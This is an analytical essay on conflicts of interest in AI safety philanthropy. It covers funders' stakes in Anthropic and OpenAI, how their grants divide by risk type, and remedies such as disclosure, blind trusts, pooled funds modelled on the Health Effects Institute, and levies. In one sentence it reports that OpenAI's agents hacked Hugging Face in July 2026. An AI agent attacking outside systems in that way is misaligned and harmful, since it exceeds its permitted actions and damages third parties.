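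More recent studies measure the influence of company research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers. It found that company-funded work was becoming less common at the top AI conferences but more influential by citations, and was citing less work from outside industry. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers on generative AI from companies and universities. The companies' 1,527 papers received about 120,000 citations, while the universities' 3,578 papers received about 79,000. In safety research, the companies had the most influence on alignment and on testing models before release.

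Companies need research on both subjects for their own products, and Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund also support both. Donors who fund this work add to a field whose direction companies already heavily influence. Companies give less attention to harm that appears only after release.

Disclosure would help readers only if researchers did it consistently. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the prominent papers in that field had ties to industry, but only a fifth disclosed any. An AI safety paper can also name its funder without disclosing the conflict of interest. *SoSBench* (2025), a test of models' safety in six scientific fields, credits Schmidt's charity, Schmidt Sciences, alongside NASA, the US National Science Foundation and several military research offices, but does not mention that Schmidt owns part of Anthropic.

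### The main funders and their stakes

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a good overview of donors' budgets, though many of its figures are estimates and some money may appear twice. The first six rows of the table below come from the bulletin. The other two rows, added for comparison, cover Humanity AI (a group of ten American foundations) and a Canadian public research programme.

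| Funder | AI grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion, for all catastrophic risks | Main donors moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn owns Anthropic shares |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 under an earlier name |
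| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Schmidt owns about 1 percent of Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | None for AI safety | $250 million | Owns a large part of OpenAI |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | About $100 million | Takes no money from major AI companies or their employees |
| Humanity AI | Not published | $100 million a year on average | No large stake known |
| Canada's AI safety research programme | $2.4 million | Not published | Public programme |

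Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided roughly 70 percent of the 2025 money in Manifund's list. Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, fund enough of the field to determine its direction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences together provided about 8 percent, so Tallinn and Schmidt now fund too little to do the same, whatever effect their investments have on their grants.

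After the couple moved their Anthropic shares, Coefficient's technical safety grants rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, according to Julian Hazell, who worked there. He linked the growth to hiring more grantmakers. The increase is only weak evidence that owning the shares had not influenced the couple's support for technical research, because Coefficient had chosen its priorities years earlier. The couple's fortune also came from Facebook, whose parent company Meta builds AI models, so any Meta shares they have kept would give them another stake in AI.

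The Humanity AI foundations are a useful comparison because they came to AI from other subjects. They have pledged $500 million over five years for work on the arts, labour, democracy, education and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten members. But they probably own some AI shares too. Fast Company puts MacArthur's assets at $9 billion, and an endowment of that size usually owns shares in the big technology companies, often through funds whose holdings don't appear on its tax return. Two other members, Omidyar Network and the Kapor Foundation, have founders who invest in technology.

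Diversification still limits how much a foundation has at stake. If a tenth of MacArthur's assets were in AI companies, a 10 percent fall in those shares would cost it 1 percent of its endowment. Its president also doesn't stand to make a personal fortune from them.

The Canadian programme is the clearest comparison but also the smallest. According to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), it awarded $2.4 million in 2025, about a quarter of what Schmidt Sciences spent on its first round.

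### Sorting the grants by risk

The next table sorts four funders' work into classes. No funder publishes its spending in these classes, so the entries rest on different kinds of evidence:

- The Tallinn column uses seven grants that his fund recommended in 2025, to METR, Palisade Research, FAR AI, AI Lab Watch, SaferAI, MIRI and the AI Futures Project. They come to $6.9 million of the roughly $29 million that the fund recommended for AI. They aren't a random sample, so they show what he is willing to fund and not the proportions.
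- The AI Safety Fund column counts the 11 projects of its second round by title.
- The columns for Schmidt Sciences and Humanity AI show what their calls for proposals invited.

Each grant counts once, under its recipient's main activity.

| Class | Schmidt Sciences, safety calls | Tallinn, seven grants | AI Safety Fund, second round | Humanity AI, 2026 open call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and safeguards | Partly invited | $0.92 million | 8 projects | Not invited |
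| Loss of control | Invited | $1.68 million | 3 projects | Not invited |
| Interpretability | Invited | None | None | Not invited |
| Present harms | Some invited in 2024 | None | None | Invited |
| Jobs | Not invited | None | None | Invited |
| Market power | Not invited | None | None | Not named |
| Limits on development | Not invited | $1.61 million | None | Not named |
| Company conduct and forecasts | Barely covered | $2.72 million | None | Not named |

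Some of these classifications are debatable. SecureBio's project on AI agents and FAR.AI's project on safeguards could count as work on loss of control, which would raise the AI Safety Fund's total in that category from three projects to five and lower the total in the other category from eight to six.

A bigger problem is that people disagree about what counts as "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that research on bias, misinformation and the private concentration of power fits the plain meaning of the term, since it aims to reduce harm from AI, but that people in the field often treat it as something else. A donor who funds such research under another name will therefore seem to neglect it. Schmidt's AI2050 fellowships, which include work on jobs and governance, are an example of such funding.

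### How the predictions hold up

Tallinn is the main exception to the prediction that investor-donors would rather fund testing than limits on development. He and Schmidt both own Anthropic shares, but only Tallinn funds work on limits, so the shares alone can't explain their choices. Humanity AI has no large stake to protect and its call doesn't mention a pause either, so funders can leave out the subject for other reasons.

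The Astralis Foundation comes closer to what the prediction implies about an independent funder. Its funding call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer, such as by supplying independent evaluators or verifying international agreements. But its partner in the call, Macroscopic, invested in Anthropic in 2021 under its former name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

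Funders without large stakes may also neglect testing. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that Humanity AI and similar initiatives fund awareness of AI's problems but not verification of actual systems. If that is right, Schmidt and Tallinn are supporting tests that other philanthropists have not funded.

The prediction that investor-donors favour risks that companies can fix fits the evidence better. Most of the AI Safety Fund's projects concern misuse, which a company can address by adding a filter. Humanity AI chose education, work and the arts, where many of the problems can't be fixed that way. This is the clearest difference in the table, but the histories of the foundations behind Humanity AI could explain it. Several funded education, labour or the arts long before chatbots existed, and would probably have chosen these subjects whatever investments they held.

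The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is far larger than any billionaire's in the table. OpenAI valued it at $130 billion in October 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation's safety programme covers biology, cybersecurity and the safety of models, as the prediction suggests, but it also covers AI's effects on young people, and the foundation is developing a separate programme on the economy. It gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits in 2026, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). These groups may use any AI product or none, but helping local charities explore AI is closer to promoting the technology than to investigating its harms.

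Little evidence supports the prediction that investor-donors prefer methods that need a company's cooperation. Humanity AI (2026) gives priority to projects that use open-weight models, but many of Schmidt's grantees probably use them too. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for AI companies that let one another inspect their security before releasing models. These inspections need the companies' cooperation, but they could also expose failures that the companies would prefer to hide, so the arrangement hardly favours them.

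On market power, none of the 18 grants in the table is mainly about competition. Humanity AI's call doesn't name it either, although the call's labour and economy section could include it. At Tallinn's fund, the recommenders who focus on freedom, including freedom from concentrated power, directed $31.2 million in 2026, about half of the round. But that group has also backed organisations such as MIRI, so its total is a poor measure of spending on market power. The lack of explicit attention to competition extends beyond the investor-donors, so it is weak evidence that their shares are the cause.

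Any small effect of donors' investments is harder to find when several donors fund the same group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters, and the AI Safety Fund also supports it. If FAR.AI's choice of research did suit AI companies, it would be very hard to tell which funder was responsible.

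### Did rich donors distract from present harms?

In 2023 several publications suggested that wealthy donors had turned attention from AI's existing harms to speculative disasters. The Washington Post reported that Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". According to *Big bang, low bar*, the article called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who found the idea closer to religion than research. A week earlier, a *Nature* editorial had told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in Congress, and quoted critics who thought the advisers' focus on remote risks helped the leading AI companies.

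Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

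The doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, the headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had more participants.

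The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the short term. They don't settle the argument about donors, because they measured public opinion and the critics were mainly complaining about universities and governments. A reader can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but foundations have limited money and congressional advisers have limited time.

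Money for present concerns has grown since 2023, which at least rules out the crudest version of the charge that concern about catastrophe draws funding away from them. Besides Humanity AI's $500 million, Current AI, launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025, started with $400 million for AI in the public interest. Some donors fund both causes. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, supports the AI Safety Fund, and has given $450,000 to meetings of scientists on AI's dangers, according to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Work on present harms might have received more without the concern about catastrophe, but nobody has a way to measure that.

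### What a fall in AI shares would do

The total donors give may soon depend much more on the price of AI shares. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that he expected AI wealth to add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public and the new donors spent a tenth of their assets each year. He was using an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the new charitable assets at $370 billion, a tenth of which is $37 billion.

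These sums cover every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. If only 5 percent of the $37 billion went to AI safety, that would be about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the 2025 total in Manifund's list. But the timing is uncertain. AsiaOne reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so how much they can give depends on the share price then.

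If donors held on to their AI shares, a fall in the share price would quickly reduce evaluators' funding. Suppose a testing group has a budget of $10 million, $8 million of it from donors who each give away a tenth of their AI shares every year. If the shares lose half their value, the donors' gifts fall to $4 million and the group's budget to $6 million. The group would probably have to dismiss staff, because salaries are most of an evaluator's spending. In early 2025 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wrote that many AI safety organisations got about 80 percent of their money from one source, Moskovitz and Tuna.

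The harm would depend on why the shares fell. If AI turned out to be less capable than investors expected, evaluators would have less to do. If a model caused a disaster and customers left, evaluators would lose money just when governments most needed them. Tallinn's mission hedging assumes the reverse.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents hacked the software site Hugging Face in July 2026. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Most of Coefficient's money so far has come from Moskovitz and Tuna, so the example is better evidence of reliance on one rich couple than of reliance on AI shares. Her argument would apply more directly if Anthropic's founders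 and employees became the main donors, because the evaluators they funded would have a financial reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well, even if those evaluators owned none.

AI safety lost a major donor in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed along with his charitable fund. People who had left their jobs to work on AI safety then had to compete for much less money. Anthropic is a very different company, but grantees who rely on its share price when they hire take a similar risk.

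### Technical research or political advocacy

Some AI safety campaigners worry more about where Anthropic money will go than about how much arrives. They expect donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic to share its view that researchers can make advanced AI safe while companies keep building it. They think these donors would fund technical work alongside the companies and give little to groups that want a treaty or a halt.

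Legal limits on lobbying by charities have the same effect, because donors who give through a foundation or a donor-advised fund will find it easier to pay for a laboratory than a campaign. The shortage of grant evaluators could add to this. Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants seriously. If new donors rely on the same people, their money may go to the kinds of projects those people already know.

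Even a donor who favours limits may avoid more confrontational campaigns. The organisation that runs Tallinn's fund has said it doesn't want to recommend work that would "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In September 2026 its chief executive acknowledged that it had not processed some applications its evaluators wanted to fund. A protest group could miss out on funding under this policy even if Tallinn owned no shares.

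The worry that donors' investments will influence what they fund may be exaggerated, since some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have already given to political campaigns for AI safety. The first large gifts after the spring of 2027 will be better evidence, because they should show whether the new donors fund groups that lobby for limits on Anthropic or only research that Anthropic can use.

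## Ways to separate a donor's investments from grant decisions

A donor can disclose his AI investments, sell them, let other people choose his grants, or pay into a fund that he does not control. Governments can also raise the money through a levy on AI companies. There is more experience with these remedies in medicine and air-pollution research than in AI.

### Publishing holdings beside grants

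The easiest remedy is for a donor to list his AI shares next to his grants. Schmidt Sciences could disclose in each call for proposals that Eric Schmidt owns about one percent of Anthropic. He would lose some privacy, but outsiders could compare his shares with his choice of topics.

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and disclosure often works badly. Sunita Sah of Cornell University described her research on disclosure in *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop. Readers can discount advice correctly only if they know how much the conflict has biased it, and they rarely do. Busy readers may even take a disclosure as a sign of expertise. Disclosure made advice worse in fields such as finance, where people expected advisers to put themselves first, and better where the norm was to put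 patients first. Sah found that disclosure worked best when it led people to give up the conflict so that they had nothing to disclose.

Disclosing a donor's investments would probably do more good than disclosing a doctor's financial interests to patients, because journalists and rival researchers have more time than a patient to look for conflicts, in this case by comparing the donor's shares with his grants. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts for those who audit AI companies. It also cites AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. A testing group that relied on funding from Jaan Tallinn would presumably have to say so, but readers might still have to find out what he owned.

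### Blind trusts, sales and gifts of shares

In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the owner's investments without telling him what the trust now holds. The owner still knows what he put in, so the trust becomes blind only as the trustee replaces those assets. Anthropic shares would have been hard to sell before the company's listing. Even now, Schmidt could guess that a trustee had not yet sold such a large stake. He would also have to pay fees and give up control of his portfolio. No major AI donor appears to have announced a blind trust.

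Selling shares in a company removes the donor's conflict of interest for that company, as it did for Ian Hogarth when he became chair of Britain's AI taskforce. The seller gives up any later rise in price and usually pays tax. An American investor who had paid tens of millions of dollars for shares now worth $17.5 billion would owe about $4 billion in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 percent, because almost the whole sum would be profit. A donor who meant to spend that money on AI safety might reasonably hesitate to sell. Schmidt would also have to sell his shares in Google, Mistral and other AI companies to remove his conflict completely.

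An American who gives shares to a charity usually avoids capital gains tax on them. Moskovitz and Tuna gave their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. After such a gift, the donor no longer profits if the share price rises, but the charity has more to spend. A donor who also runs the charity therefore still has a reason to want the company to do well, though a less selfish one. The charity can reduce this conflict further by selling the shares soon.

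### What US tax law requires of foundations

US law forbids self-dealing, which covers most transactions between a private foundation and its insiders. Insiders include the foundation's managers and large donors, their close relatives, and companies they largely own. Schmidt's foundation could accept his Anthropic shares as a gift but could not buy them from him, even at a bargain price.

US law also limits how much of a company a foundation may own. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, a private foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35 percent if unrelated people have effective control. A foundation that exceeds the limit may owe an initial tax of 10 percent on the value of the excess. The IRS explains that Congress passed the rule in 1969 to stop people from keeping control of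 a business by transferring much of it to their own foundation.

That rule affects founders more than investors. Musk's own voting shares in SpaceX count towards the limit, so a private foundation he created could keep only a small holding. Schmidt's one percent stake in Anthropic is far below the limit.

Neither rule stops a donor from letting his investments influence his choice of grants. His foundation can pay a university to study AI risks while his family office owns AI shares. If the research raises the value of those shares, the law would normally treat his gain as incidental. The rules also don't cover a limited liability company that makes grants, such as Schmidt Futures.

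### Letting other people choose the grants

A donor can keep his shares and delegate individual grant decisions to others. Tallinn's S-process and Schmidt Sciences' use of outside reviewers both work this way to some extent, but they take up reviewers' time and leave the donor some influence.

Sah suggested going further by not telling researchers whose money they receive. One hospital set up a central fund that companies could pay into, but after each award it revealed the source and had the doctor write a thank-you note. Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, worked at two institutions that tried to pool company donations. The companies withdrew their money, presumably because they would get no recognition or influence.

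A philanthropist who mainly wants safer AI should object less than a drug company would to letting a committee choose the grants. He might still refuse because he thinks he would choose better ones, so a refusal would not prove that he was protecting his shares.

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund that an independent nonprofit would run with advice from industry and civil society. It cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute managed. When Meridian closed, the AI companies' own association took over that fund, so a new one would need rules about who could replace its manager.

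### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has kept a pooled fund going since 1980. It studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry. Congress had required vehicle makers in 1977 to test the health effects of their emissions. The result was "dueling, defensive science", according to Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, who was then HEI's president. The EPA's head and the industry's chief executives agreed to set up an independent body, which works as follows:

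1. The sponsors, scientists and environmental groups advise on a five-year plan of topics.
2. A board that both the EPA and the core industry sponsors have approved appoints two committees, without needing the sponsors' consent.
3. The research committee chooses studies by open competition. Its members may not work for the EPA or a core industry sponsor.
4. A separate review committee, which had no part in the study, examines the final report. HEI publishes the report with the committee's commentary, whether the results are positive or negative.

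The researchers can also publish in journals without HEI's approval. HEI takes no policy positions because, if it did, people might suspect that its later studies were meant to support those positions.

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that EPA and industry officials considered the research credible, and that the EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar. But the EPA rated about 44 percent or more of the research as highly relevant to current policy. Sponsors who cannot choose the studies may not get the ones they most need.

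HEI's best-known test involved the Harvard Six Cities study, which in 1993 had linked fine-particle pollution to higher death rates. The EPA relied on that study and an American Cancer Society study when it set new limits in 1997. After industry groups and lawmakers questioned the data, HEI arranged an independent reanalysis, and the original researchers gave it full access. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first audited a sample of the data and recalculated the results, then tried other statistical models to see whether the results held up. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* reports that the audit found discrepancies in the date of death in two of 250 cases, and in workplace exposure to dust or fumes in about 6 percent of questionnaires.

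The reanalysis, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings, even though stricter pollution limits could cost HEI's industry sponsors money. It did not end the political argument, and Scott Pruitt later revived complaints about "secret science" as EPA administrator, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

HEI still describes its funding as balanced, but the figures in Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) are less even:

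| Source of revenue | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

Public funding can be as uncertain as a donor's. The EPA provided more than half of the total in the later year, but its grants for the main programme had almost halved. In July 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the EPA was closing its research office, one of HEI's listed sponsors. In September, the EPA awarded HEI another $15 million over five years, or $3 million a year, according to HigherGov.

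Gary Ruskin, who runs the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, rejected partnerships like HEI for food and chemical research. He told the National Academies workshop that company documents showed Coca-Cola and makers of ultra-processed food promoting such partnerships to limit regulation. The food industry has its own body, the International Life Sciences Institute, which claims to be neutral. Mars left it at the end of 2018, complaining of "advocacy-led studies", according to *Pushing partnerships*.

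Bero told the workshop that independent investigators and funders should control research from beginning to end. HEI does not fully meet this standard because its sponsors advise on research topics.

### The tobacco industry's research council

In 1954 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. They wanted to create doubt about the link between smoking and disease. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill had convinced the company heads that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. Kearns and colleagues found that the committee hired its associate scientific director from the sugar industry's research foundation.

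The council lasted more than four decades. A 1998 legal settlement required it to dissolve, and a 2006 court ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) and the Council for Tobacco Research both pooled money from competing companies, but HEI's main sponsors, the EPA and vehicle makers, often had opposing interests. The EPA had to defend its rules and the vehicle makers had to pay to comply with them, so each had a reason to stop the other from choosing a biased board. The tobacco companies all wanted the same research findings, and no public agency shared control of the council with them.

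An AI safety fund sponsored only by AI companies and their shareholders also lacks an opposing sponsor. Its founders may be sincere, unlike the tobacco executives, but they have similar financial interests. Giving a government or a consumer group an equal say in appointing the board would help more than adding another shareholder.

### Access to unreleased models

AI evaluators need a developer's permission to test its unreleased models, whereas HEI's researchers can measure the air beside a road without a carmaker's permission. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even an independently funded evaluator would therefore have a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

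*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on the result, and have legal protection for agreed tests. Companies may still want to review findings for trade secrets, which can delay publication. A law guaranteeing access would put evaluators in a stronger position than a contract they had to renegotiate for each model.

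The shortage of experts also makes it difficult to set strict rules about who can take part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls it impractical to exclude everyone who has had ties to a frontier company. HEI's president made a similar argument about air-pollution scientists in a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats. He would have excluded only people with "a real and current conflict of interest". A reasonable compromise would be a waiting period before former employees can test their old company's models.

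Removing financial conflicts of interest would leave political and ideological ones, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator who owns no shares may still be convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that such fears are absurd.

### A levy on AI companies

A levy could let a public body, rather than donors, decide which work to fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends making companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. Before the AI debate, *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* suggested independent research funds to which industry must contribute.

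Public budgets are small compared with private ones. The funders on Manifund's list gave almost $600 million in 2025, about 240 times as much as Canada's AI safety research programme. A levy on the leading AI companies could close that gap. If their combined revenue were $120 billion, a 0.5 percent levy on it would raise $600 million a year.

Most proposals to tax AI have other aims. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taxing training data to slow AI development, with some of the money going to safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei has raised the possibility of taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income.

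Bernie Sanders has proposed an AI tax that companies would pay in shares. A critic cited in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* objects that the government cannot regulate companies neutrally if it partly owns them. The tax would give the government the same kind of conflict of interest that Schmidt and Tallinn have. A cash levy on revenue would still create a weaker conflict, because the evaluators' budget would grow with the industry. Congress could limit that conflict by setting the budget in advance and adjusting the levy's rate each year to match.

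### How much money strict separation would remove

Some fields have refused all money from donors with conflicts of interest. After two posters at a 2004 meeting acknowledged funding from Philip Morris, an international society of tobacco-control researchers declared that it had no place for tobacco-funded research (Hedley, 2004, *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*). The usual objection to doing the same in AI safety is that most of the field's funding would disappear.

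How much funding a ban on conflicted donors would remove depends on who counts as conflicted. In Manifund's figures for 2025, Tallinn's fund, Schmidt Sciences and Macroscopic together provided about 13 percent of the money. A ban on donors with Anthropic shares would have removed at most that much, unless it also counted the stake Moskovitz and Tuna had given away. Counting that stake would have excluded Coefficient Giving as well, removing more than 80 percent of the money.

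A ban on conflicted money would turn away more funding as Anthropic's founders and employees start to give, and it would also exclude the OpenAI Foundation's safety grants. Unless a levy replaced the money, evaluators would have to dismiss staff or ask the companies they test to pay them, which would be a worse conflict of interest. HEI's approach of accepting conflicted money under strict rules is more practical.
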